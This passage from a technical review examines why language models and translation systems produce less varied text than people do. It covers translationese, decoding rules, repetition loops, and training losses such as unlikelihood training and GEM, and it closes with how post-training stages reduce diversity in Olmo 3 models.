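| Text | Human MTLD | Google, neural | Google, phrase-based | Microsoft, neural |
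|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer manual | 85 | 87 | 92 | 86 |
| Cookbook | 164 | 197 | 188 | 163 |
| Novel | 148 | 159 | 178 | 176 |

The machines scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons. The way they translated single terms explains much of this. The cookbook's translator rendered "food processor" as "multipraktik" 102 times and as "strojček" three times. Google's neural system used 14 renderings. The most common was "kuhalnik hrane", literally "food cooker", and the words for "tomato" and "washing machine" appeared once each. By collision probability, the translator had 1.1 effective renderings and the system had 3.4. In the novel, the same system translated "grin" with several verbs that don't exist in Slovene and sometimes left it in English.

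Jon reports that Brglez and Vintar concluded that the apparent diversity often came from errors and inconsistency. Their material also shows that less variety can be better, because a recipe that uses two names for one appliance will confuse the cook. Errors and inconsistency are less of a concern in the Europarl studies, because they would have raised the machine translations' diversity scores, which were still lower than those of the human translations.

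### Literal translation by language models

Large language models learn mostly from untranslated text, so one might expect their translations to read naturally. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Literalism*, 2025) tested this by having models from 2023 and 2024 translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. Three expert translators marked every passage that was unnatural because it followed the source too closely. A document counted as seriously affected if the marked passages made up more than a fifth of it.

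By that standard, 45 per cent of the Chinese translations and 51 per cent of the English ones were seriously affected. For Chinese, the share ranged from 36 per cent for ALMA-13B, a specialised translation model, to 76 per cent for Mistral-7B, a general chat model. Asking for a natural style in the prompt did not reliably help. But when GPT-4 revised its own translations, the share of affected documents fell from 43 to 25 per cent, so it could evidently write more naturally than it did when translating.

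Literalness is different from safe word choice. Li and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each translation under Llama-3.1-8B without showing it the source, so the score measured only how predictable the text was in its own language. Texts with more unnatural passages tended to have higher perplexity, most clearly in Chinese. In one German–English example, "gain more quality of life" had a perplexity of 620, and the revised "improve the quality of life" had 28. If the model had simply chosen the more common phrase, it would have produced the revised version. The literal phrase is probable only given the German sentence, which contains a word for "gain".

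Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) tested the influence of the source text directly in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*. They collected 600 subtitle sentences that OPUS-MT, a small specialised system, had translated unidiomatically, and wrote a better Swedish version of each. They then checked which version each of 16 small language models assigned a higher probability per token. When given only the Swedish, the models assigned the human version a higher probability in 46 to 58 per cent of cases. When the prompt asked for a translation and included the English sentence, the figure fell for every model, to between 32 and 49 per cent. Adding earlier sentences from the film usually reversed part of the drop, presumably because they made the intended meaning clearer.

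The source sentence shifts the models towards literal wording, though they had little preference for idiomatic Swedish even without it. None of the 16 models has more than 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

The same dataset includes translations by GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025. Their type-token ratio was 34.8 per cent, against 35.0 for the human versions and 33.0 for OPUS-MT. The annotators judged GPT-5's version as good as the human one in about 40 per cent of cases and better in another 6 per cent. The comparison is biased towards the human versions over OPUS-MT, because the annotators chose sentences that OPUS-MT had translated badly and wrote their own versions to improve on its output. The sample is also too small, at fewer than 4,000 words per version, to show much about rare vocabulary. Kunz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by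 Kong and Macken, which similarly found that language models used a more varied vocabulary than specialised translation systems, although a classifier could still tell the models' translations from human ones almost perfectly.

A translation can have a nearly human type-token ratio and still be worded literally. In one scene, police officers offer to make an alleged criminal "look clean". Both GPT-5 and OPUS-MT translated "clean" literally as "ren", where the idiomatic word would be "fläckfri" (spotless). OPUS-MT also turned "this dope watch" into a "drug watch", which is a rarer word than a good translator would have used.

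### Traces of translation in text written directly

Language models may write this way even when they aren't translating. For *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate original human texts from human translations, using features such as sentence length, part-of-speech sequences and the frequency of small grammatical words. The classifiers were right more than 99 per cent of the time on human texts in German, Spanish, Greek and English. The researchers then applied them to texts that two models had written directly in each language.

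| Language | Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled as translated | Llama 3.3 70B, labelled as translated |
|---|---|---|
| German | 60.2% | 37.6% |
| Spanish | 56.6% | 34.7% |

The shares were lower in Greek and in Pashto, a language with far less training text. The classifier also applied the label to some of the English output. When the human texts came from a more strictly selected group of native speakers, the classifier found almost no traces of translation in English, while the German figures were 18 to 26 points higher.

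German authors use "auch" (also) more often than translators do, whereas "äußerst" (extremely) is typical of translations. The models largely avoided "äußerst", which a reader might notice, but their use of "auch" was closer to that of translators than to that of authors. Such differences hardly affect the number of distinct words in a text.

The percentages should be read with some caution. A two-label classifier has to mark every text as original or translated, even if it resembles neither. Llama's Spanish had unusually few articles, which lowered its score but has nothing to do with translation. One of the researchers, a native German speaker, checked 60 German sentences and marked none of Gemini's as translated.

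Valentini and colleagues consider two main explanations. The models may work partly in English internally, or they may imitate the many translations in their training data. The lower shares for Greek and Pashto fit the second explanation if less of the training text in those languages is translated, but the study includes no data on that.

### Training on translated text

A model that fits its training data well will reproduce their vocabulary, including any losses caused by translation. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) measured the consequences in English. She trained small models of 125 million parameters on web pages that Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on pages originally written in English.

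In 100-megabyte samples, the native English pages contained about 836,000 distinct space-separated strings, while the translated pages contained between 351,000 and 611,000. Not all of this difference is lost vocabulary, because the pages had different contents and a translation system probably corrects many of the misspellings that inflate such counts in web text.

The native model, trained on a gigabyte of text, had a perplexity of 15.3 on unseen English web pages, compared with 21.0 to 26.0 for the models trained on a gigabyte of translated text. This test favoured the native model because its training data came from the same collection as the test pages. The gap was smaller on news text from another source, where the native model had a perplexity of 11.8 and the best translation-trained model had 13.3. The native model also did better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical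 ones, choosing the grammatical sentence in a pair about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 to 74 per cent for the others.

Lost vocabulary explained only part of this. With 100 megabytes of training text, models trained on more varied translations had lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.56 on the texts from outside the web collection). With a gigabyte, the correlation disappeared. The quality of the translations predicted perplexity much better at both sizes, with correlations of about −0.85. Kunz did not measure how varied the models' own writing was. Models thousands of times larger may also respond differently.

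The effect of machine-translated training data also depends on whether it is the text the model learns to produce or only the input. In their 2019 experiment, Vanmassenhove and her co-authors trained a second set of systems on English input machine-translated from the French, with the original human French text as the target output. On unseen sentences, the new Transformer had a Yule's I of 6.8, compared with 6.5 for the original, and the phrase-based system's score rose from 21.1 to 25.8. Machine-translated input therefore didn't narrow the vocabulary of the output when the target text was human.

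The examples to imitate can themselves be poor. Li and colleagues had their experts check 500 human reference translations from the data used to fine-tune ALMA. In 40 per cent of the English–Chinese references and 34 per cent of the German–English ones, more than a fifth of the text was unnaturally literal. They then asked GPT-4 to revise the references and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The experts ranked three versions of the model, where 1 is best:

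| Training references | English–Chinese | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Fresh translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals revised by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The fresh translations helped much less than the revised ones, so the improvement did not come only from imitating GPT-4. This is good evidence that fine-tuning data cause part of the literalness. It is less certain that the revised data also make translations more varied. The share of content words rose slightly, from 50.9 to 52.2 per cent in the longer Chinese texts, but the researchers did not count distinct words, and their main automatic measure of naturalness was low perplexity. They also improved naturalness and estimated quality by removing the fifth of the references with the highest perplexity. Such a filter removes literal phrases, but it can also remove unusual words that a good translator chose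 on purpose.

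## Experiments that change the decoder or the training loss

Comparing finished texts can show that variety is missing, but seldom why. Researchers learn more by changing one part of a system and keeping the rest fixed. If a new decoding rule restores the variety of human text in an unchanged model, then training had not removed it. Restoring it with a new training loss under the same decoding rule is weaker evidence that the old loss was at fault, because the new loss may be compensating for a fault elsewhere.

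### Dull replies in dialogue

Li and colleagues' 2015 dialogue system, trained on film subtitles, gave one of four stock replies, such as "I don't know" and "Oh my god", 32 per cent of the time. Only 0.45 per cent of sentences in the subtitles contained "I don't know".

Better replies appeared further down the system's list of candidates. For the question "what is your name?", "I don't know." had an average log-probability of −0.91 per word, and "My name is Robert." had −1.55. This ranking could occur even without a training error. Suppose that 5 per cent of people answer "I don't know" and the rest give one of 1,000 equally common names. Each name then has a probability of 0.095 per cent, so "I don't know" is more than 50 times as probable as any other single reply. A perfect model would rank it first, although plain sampling would produce it only once in 20 attempts on average.

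Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply *T* to a message *S* by mutual information, which subtracts credit for being probable regardless of the message:

$$\hat T=\arg\max_T\{\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T)\}$$

The table shows this score per word for the two replies above, with λ = 0.5. The values conditioned on the question come from the study, and the values without it are invented for illustration.

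| Reply | Given the question | Without the question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.91 | −1.0 | −0.41 |
| My name is Robert. | −1.55 | −2.5 | −0.30 |

"My name is Robert" now wins, because it is rare in general but much less rare after this question. By Bayes' rule, the score also rewards replies from which one could guess the message:

$$\hat T=\arg\max_T\{(1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S)+\lambda\log p(S\mid T)\}$$

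Subtracting log *p*(*T*) in the first formula penalises fluent language as well as dull language, which led to ungrammatical replies until the researchers limited the penalty to the first few words. In the second formula, *p*(*S*|*T*) can be estimated only once a reply is complete, so they used beam search to produce a list of candidates and re-ranked it with a second model trained to predict messages from replies.

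The results on Twitter conversations were as follows. BLEU measures overlap with human replies, and distinct-2 is the share of different word pairs.

| Method | BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| Greedy choice | 4.51 | 0.148 |
| Subtracting log *p*(*T*) | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| Re-ranking with *p*(*S*\|*T*) | 5.22 | 0.270 |
| Older phrase-based system | 3.60 | 0.351 |

Human judges preferred the re-ranked replies to those from beam search, by a small but statistically significant margin. The judges had been instructed to prefer specific replies to generic ones, so the preference was partly built into the test. They also preferred the re-ranked replies to the phrase-based system's replies, which had more varied word pairs.

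Re-ranking helped less than subtraction on film subtitles. Li and colleagues attributed this to candidate lists that were already dull. The review *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) notes that several later methods therefore tried to make the lists more varied. The more specific answers were also not always sensible. After the change, the top answer to "What is your name?" was "Blue!", ahead of "Peter." and "Tyler."

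Li and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective for safe replies, but they trained every model by likelihood and used mutual information only when choosing a reply. Re-ranking cannot recover a reply to which the model gives almost no probability. Their results therefore suggest that the trained models still gave specific replies some probability, but that searching for the most probable reply passed over them. They considered sampling but rejected it on the grounds that it adds noise to an inadequate objective.

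### Decoding rules for open-ended text

In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues compared decoding rules on the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, leaving the model unchanged. The model continued the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. The table shows the perplexity of each set of texts, measured with GPT-2, their Self-BLEU (from 0 to 1, where higher means more alike), and the share that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times.

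| Source | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Greedy choice | 1.5 | 0.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.28 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.9 | 0.39 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.8 | 0.32 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.32 | 0.36% |

A perplexity of 1.5 means that the typical word had a probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.08 for human text. Greedy choice and beam search therefore produced far more predictable text than people do. Wider beams led to less looping, largely because they produced shorter texts.

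Text generated by plain sampling fell into repetitive loops as often as human text and came close to it in vocabulary, but its perplexity was nearly twice as high. Holtzman and colleagues described the model as "confusing itself" because the unlikely words it samples become a strange context for the next ones. One such sample, about stranded whales, included an apparent bird species called "umidauda".

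The researchers also used a combined score of quality and diversity, based on how well a classifier can separate human from machine text using human ratings and model probabilities. A score of 1 means that it cannot separate them. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k with 640 words 0.94, plain sampling 0.67 and top-k with 40 words 0.19. Truncated sampling scored almost zero until the researchers mixed in 10 per cent of the full distribution, because the score is low for any rule that makes human word choices impossible. The two top-k scores differ far more from each other than the higher one differs from the nucleus sampling score, so how much of the distribution a rule kept mattered more here than which truncation rule it was.

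Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that human text is improbable because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models would therefore not solve the problem. People may well do this, but human text can be improbable even if they don't. In the earlier example of ten choices between synonyms, the most probable text was atypical, although the example assumed no such habit.

See, Pappu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, tested the effects of both decoding and more training data. They compared the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories from an internet writing forum, with a specialised story model trained on the same forum. GPT-2 was trained on 45 times as much text in total. Each model wrote 1,000 stories of 150 words at many settings of top-k sampling, from *k* = 1 (greedy choice) to the whole vocabulary (plain sampling).

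At *k* = 10, only 42.4 per cent of the words in the specialised model's stories were distinct, compared with 60.0 per cent in human stories. As *k* rose towards the size of the vocabulary, both models approached the human level. At equal *k*, GPT-2's additional training data made almost no difference to repetition, although GPT-2 used somewhat rarer words. See and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the human rate of repetition and that truncation had distorted it.

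This is good evidence that decoding caused the repetition in these stories. But the study had no human ratings, and a text can repeat words at the right rate while making little sense, so the result doesn't show that the plain samples were good stories.

### How a phrase comes to repeat itself

Greedy decoding doesn't by itself explain why the text gets stuck in loops, because a model could in principle choose the most probable word every time and still move on to a new subject. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase was repeated, the model became more likely to repeat it again. This was true of the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, even phrases picked at random.

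Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Diversity of Neural Text Generation via Inverse Probability Weighting*, had the smallest GPT-2 continue the line "She walks in beauty" 5,000 times with nucleus sampling, then looked for stretches of 200 tokens with a very small vocabulary. In one sample that kept repeating the line, the model at first spread its probability over many words at the positions of "She" and "walks". By the third repetition, those two words were clearly the most likely at their positions, and "in" and "beauty" had almost all of the probability at theirs. Across the looping samples, a repeated word's probability approached 1 after a few appearances.

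If each token in a five-token phrase has a probability of 0.9, the whole phrase repeats with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and sampling will usually leave the loop after one or two more repetitions. At 0.99 per token, the probability is 0.95, and the phrase will repeat about 19 more times on average. Greedy decoding stays in the loop as long as the repeated tokens remain the most probable. A loop therefore requires both a model that raises the probability of repeated phrases and a decoder that keeps choosing them.

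Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the most probable words wherever the model gave several words a high probability, so that the least probable of this group became the most likely choice. At settings where the texts matched the perplexity of human writing, they were more varied than texts produced with nucleus sampling. But the method was very sensitive to its settings, and looser truncation ruined the text.

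It may be reasonable for a phrase's probability to rise as it repeats. In human writing, a phrase that has appeared three times in a row is probably part of a refrain or a list, so a fourth appearance is likely. This becomes a problem when the decoder, rather than a human writer, produced the first three.

This is one form of exposure bias, the idea that generation goes wrong because likelihood training shows the model only human contexts and never its own output. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that small errors in predicting the next word therefore accumulate and that likelihood training does nothing to correct them. The theory of the loss partly supports this, because the KL divergence that training reduces is an average over human contexts. A low value is therefore weak evidence of what the model does after a sentence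 that no person would write. The incoherence of plain samples fits this account well.

Exposure bias is less convincing as an explanation of repetition. Plain sampling also feeds the model its own output, yet See and colleagues found that sampled text repeated words about as often as human text does. Exposure bias also cannot explain a result from Welleck and colleagues, who gave their model only human text as context, so it had seen none of its own output. The model's most probable next word had already occurred in the previous 128 words 62 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the words people actually wrote next.

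### Penalising repetition during training

Welleck and colleagues took that result as evidence against the likelihood objective. They trained a Transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue held-out passages. With greedy decoding, 43 per cent of the n-grams it produced were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. They argued that likelihood training fits the whole distribution over next words and gives too little weight to which word is most probable, although greedy decoding and beam search depend on that.

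The comparison of 62 and 49 per cent is weaker evidence than it appears. The most probable next word tends to be common, and common words are the most likely to have occurred already. So even if a model matched human probabilities perfectly, its top predictions would repeat earlier words more often than people's actual choices do. The experiment that changed the loss is more informative.

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to a set *C* of unwanted words. For each position *t*, the loss is

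$$L_t=-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log\big(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The set of unwanted words contains every word that has already appeared in the context, except the correct next word. Suppose an article is listing languages and has already mentioned Spanish. The correct next word is "German", to which the model gives a probability of 0.2. It gives "Spanish" 0.6 and all other words 0.2 combined. If "Spanish" is the only unwanted word and the penalty's weight α is 1, the likelihood term is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and the penalty is −log(1 − 0.6), or 0.92. Lowering the probability of "Spanish" to 0.1 would reduce the penalty to 0.11.

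The table shows how strongly one training step pushes each raw score up or down.

| Loss | German | Spanish | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Likelihood and unlikelihood | +1.1 | −1.2 | +0.1 |

The penalty doubles the push against "Spanish", and some of the benefit goes to words that the training text did not use here.

Welleck and colleagues also applied the penalty to text generated by the model, which addresses exposure bias directly. Given 50 tokens of an article, the model generated the next 100 greedily. The loss then penalised each token that belonged to a repeated four-token sequence. This stage took only 1,500 updates, about half of which used the model's own text.

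| Training | Decoding | Repeated four-word sequences | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Greedy | 44.2% | 10,800 |
| Likelihood | Beam search | 52.3% | 9,500 |
| With penalty on human text | Greedy | 28.3% | 13,200 |
| With both penalties | Greedy | 5.8% | 15,400 |
| With both penalties | Beam search | 1.3% | 19,100 |
| Human text | – | 0.6% | 19,800 |

With the same decoder, the new loss almost eliminated the loops. When both models used beam search, crowd workers preferred texts from the model trained with the new loss to those from the likelihood model 82 per cent of the time. When the likelihood model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the new model's beam-search texts 59 per cent of the time, which was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers preferred the new model's texts in this second comparison 83 per cent of the time.

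These results show that a different loss can make beam search usable for open-ended text. They are weaker evidence that the likelihood loss caused the loops. A penalty on repetition will reduce repetition whatever its cause, and this one also moves the model away from human probabilities. Suppose people would write one earlier word next half the time. With α at 1, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of one third. After training with the penalty on human text, the model's perplexity on human text rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.9.

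Removing repetition within each text can also leave the texts more alike. For the master's thesis *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, Nguyen (2021) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the Harry Potter novels, with and without unlikelihood training. With greedy decoding, unlikelihood training cut the share of repeated four-token sequences from 58.4 to 0.4 per cent. But Self-BLEU between continuations of different passages rose from 0.65 to 0.78, meaning they shared more phrases. The continuations tended to drift towards the Ministry of Magic or the return to Hogwarts, whatever the opening.

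The unlikelihood penalty acts on words already used in the current text, so it does not discourage the model from repeating itself across stories. The comparison is not quite fair, because the unlikelihood model was trained for one pass through the novels and the likelihood model for four. After four passes, the unlikelihood model produced gibberish. Across all decoding settings, Nguyen found no clear winner in the balance between quality and diversity.

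### Why a higher temperature may not restore coverage

If likelihood training leaves rare wordings in the model, raising the temperature might seem enough to bring them out. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, argue that it often isn't. They separate two measures: precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible as human text, and recall is the share of human outputs that the model covers. Strictly speaking, a language model covers everything, because it gives every word some probability. They therefore use a graded version of recall, in which *P* is the human distribution, *Q* the model's, and λ a small number:

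$$\beta_\lambda=\sum_y\min\big(P(y),\,Q(y)/\lambda\big)$$

With λ at 0.1, a human wording counts in full if the model gives it at least a tenth of its human probability.

Suppose people in some context write "begin" 95 per cent of the time and "commence" 5 per cent. A model gives "begin" 90 per cent and "commence" 5 per cent, and spreads the remaining 5 per cent evenly over 50,000 unsuitable words.

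| Temperature | "begin" | "commence" | Unsuitable words | Recall at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5.0% | 5% | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 61% | 5.5% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.4% | 98% | 0.23 |

"Commence" gains almost no probability at a temperature of 1.2, while the unsuitable words gain much more. At 2, they crowd out both good words. The problem is greatest where few words are acceptable. Verine and colleagues used a strong model to estimate how many words are plausible at each step. Only 0.03 per cent of the vocabulary held 90 per cent of the probability in programming contests, compared with 3.9 per cent in stories. When they raised the temperature on these two tasks, recall improved little or not at all before it fell.

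An alternative is to train the model for recall and lower the temperature afterwards if precision matters more. The c-Div family of losses multiplies the usual loss for each word by *q*^(1−α), where *q* is the model's current probability for the word. At α = 1 the weight is always 1, which is likelihood training. At α = 1.4, a word with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 6.3 and a word with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 1.3, so training concentrates on words whose probability is too low. At α = 0.5, the formula gives an older loss, GOLD, which gives more weight to words that are already probable. A second new loss, λ-PR, excludes words once their probability is high enough.

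The results for story writing show the expected exchange between the two measures.

| Model | Loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | Likelihood | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | GOLD | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | c-Div | 54.2 | 11.9 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Likelihood | 83.3 | 4.4 |
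| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | λ-PR | 57.1 | 26.9 |

For OLMo, λ-PR raised recall by about two fifths with almost no drop in precision. For Llama, recall rose sixfold, but precision fell by 26 points. Verine and colleagues also found that training could be less stable with the new losses than with the ordinary one.

In their programming results, precision is the chance that one program is correct, and recall is the chance that at least one of 100 is correct minus precision. Recall can therefore rise simply because single programs have become worse. With c-Div, OLMo's recall rose from 36.6 to 46.1, but its precision fell from 42.0 to 30.1. The sum of the two, which is the chance of at least one correct program in 100, fell from 78.6 to 76.2 per cent. For Llama, the same sum rose from 47.8 to 51.6 per cent, so that model did solve more problems.

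### Fine-tuning losses that protect alternatives

Fine-tuning data often contain only one answer per prompt, although many others would be acceptable. If the example answer mentions coffee, likelihood training lowers the probability of tea and every other word. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss called GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation) to preserve such alternatives.

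GEM takes probability mainly from the words that the model currently favours and less from the rest. It computes a sharpened copy *q* of the model's distribution *f*, with a setting β between 0 and 1, and uses *q* to decide how much each word must give up:

$$q(y)=\frac{f(y)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}f(y')^{1/\beta}},\qquad L=\sum_{y}q(y)\,\big[\log f(y)-\log f(y_{\text{example}})\big]$$

Suppose a model gives four words the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example answer uses the third word. One training step pushes their raw scores as follows.

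| Loss | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 (example) | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |
| GEM, β close to 0 | −1.00 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |

GEM's upward push on the example word also weakens sooner. When that word has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has the rest, the push is 0.10 under likelihood training and 0.04 under GEM with β = 0.7.

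Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three passes through a general instruction dataset. The entropy of its output was 0.42 with likelihood training and 0.76 with GEM. Two common ways of reducing overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the input, left it at 0.41 and 0.43. The quality of single outputs hardly changed. On programming problems, 32.7 per cent of the likelihood model's programs and 32.6 per cent of GEM's were correct. But with 100 attempts per problem, GEM solved 82.5 per cent and the likelihood model 75.5 per cent. In chat, where a scoring model chose the best of 32 answers, GEM's win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher than the likelihood model's.

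Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proved that GEM is equivalent to a simpler procedure, which fits a sharpened version of the model to the data by ordinary likelihood training and then generates from the unsharpened version. If training reached its optimum, this would give the same result as training by likelihood and sampling at a temperature of 1/β, or about 1.43. Real fine-tuning stops well before that, so the two can differ in practice.

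The equivalence also means that GEM's target distribution is more varied than its training data. If writers choose "start", "begin" and "commence" with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, GEM's target with β at 0.7 is 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The c-Div loss with α at 1.4 has nearly the same target, because it raises each human probability to the power 1/1.4. Both targets give zero probability to words that people never use, whereas raising the temperature of a trained model also makes its unsuitable words more likely.

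Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety to fine-tuning, which they say neglects rare patterns in its own data and makes the model forget alternatives it learned earlier. Their tempered focal loss combines GEM with a weight that emphasises words to which the model gives too little probability. The table shows the results for Mistral-12B on short writing instructions. Self-BLEU ranges from 0 to 100, and a model judge scored quality from 0 to 5.

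| Training | Self-BLEU | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Likelihood | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| Tempered focal loss | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The methods ranked in the same order on nearly all of the six models tested. GEM and tempered focal loss recovered much of the variety with a small loss of quality. The outputs of λ-PR shared almost no phrases, but they were so poor that the researchers dropped the method from most later tests.

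GEM's advantage in repeated attempts did not extend to every task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the chance of finding at least one correct answer for all three models that Klypa and Cherednichenko tested. For Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, that chance fell from 81.7 to 76.2 per cent. Tempered focal loss raised the same model's chance to 88.0 per cent but lowered its average success rate per attempt from 60.1 to 46.8 per cent.

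Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, report a clearer failure of GEM. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base for one pass through the instruction dataset that Li, Chen and colleagues had used. On the programming test HumanEval+, single attempts succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time after likelihood training and 22.9 per cent after GEM. With four attempts, the figures were 69.6 and 46.3 per cent, so the extra variety did not make up for the lower accuracy. The GEM figures come from a single training run.

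Another method in that comparison preserved specific alternatives from the base model. At each position, it took the ten words that the base model ranked highest, excluding the example word, and penalised the new model only if its preferences among them became weaker. Wang and colleagues' model solved 54.6 per cent of a set of harder mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 28.0 per cent after likelihood training and 48.1 per cent for the base model. Much of the damage from fine-tuning in this experiment therefore seems to come from forgetting, which a flatter distribution would not repair. The tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the model's answers also became more varied.

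*SED-SFT* (2026) proposes preserving variety only at positions where several continuations are reasonable. It argues that preserving variety elsewhere is unnecessary and may reduce accuracy. In a calculation, for example, there may be several good ways to begin the next step but only one correct digit after the equals sign.

### What a successful remedy proves about the cause

Loops disappeared both when See and colleagues sampled from an ordinary model and when Welleck and colleagues retrained a model with an unlikelihood loss and kept beam search. Neither result shows whether the decoder or the training is at fault, because a loop depends on both and changing either can prevent it. The sampling result is more informative about what the model had learned in training. Plain sampling adds no preference for variety, so the model must already have learned the human rate of repetition. The unlikelihood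 loss does add a preference, so it could as easily hide a fault in the decoder as correct one in the training.

If training reached its ideal end point, a model trained with GEM would have the same outputs as a likelihood model at a higher temperature. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell whether the new loss or a new temperature had produced them. An improvement over likelihood training at a temperature of 1 therefore does not show that the likelihood loss was at fault. A better control would set the likelihood model's temperature so that its outputs are as diverse as the GEM model's, then compare how many of each model's outputs are acceptable.

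Even that control can't show whether likelihood training removed variety that people have, because GEM is designed to produce more variety than its data contain. Answering that question requires several human answers to each prompt and plain samples from the model. Skobelev and colleagues had such data for survey questions, and fine-tuning with the ordinary likelihood loss brought their models to the human level of variety. The same check isn't possible on a dataset with one answer per prompt, because it doesn't record how much people would have differed.

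## Where diversity is lost between the base model and the chat model

If developers save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each training stage, researchers can sample from every checkpoint and see which stages reduce diversity.

Earlier studies disagreed about which stage of post-training reduces diversity. As Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) summarise in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the standard form of preference tuning, reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Dang and colleagues (2025) found the loss in supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, while Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO in storytelling. West and Potts (2025) concluded more broadly that base models produce more diverse outputs than aligned ones.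 *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. These studies used different models, tasks and data, any of which could explain the disagreement.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data and the checkpoints from every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints with seven billion parameters each, all trained from the same base model.

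The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models. Both lineages then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For six RL-Zero models, the developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

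The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, programs and mathematics to stories and questions on contested topics. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, removed any written-out reasoning, and calculated the average embedding distance between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

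| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The 38 per cent loss in the Instruct lineage is a net figure. Its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had kept only 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and the second round of fine-tuning raised this to 62 per cent. The same training method therefore lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another. The theory of likelihood training predicts this, because a model that fits the answers of two similar teachers will reproduce their narrow range.

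The effect of DPO also depended on what came before it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Think models lost 66 per cent of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 13 per cent in DPO, while the Instruct models lost 8 and 48 per cent. A researcher could therefore agree with Liu or blame supervised fine-tuning, depending on which models they tested. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can remove little more diversity once a model's preferred and rejected answers are alike. No stage always had the same effect, however. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

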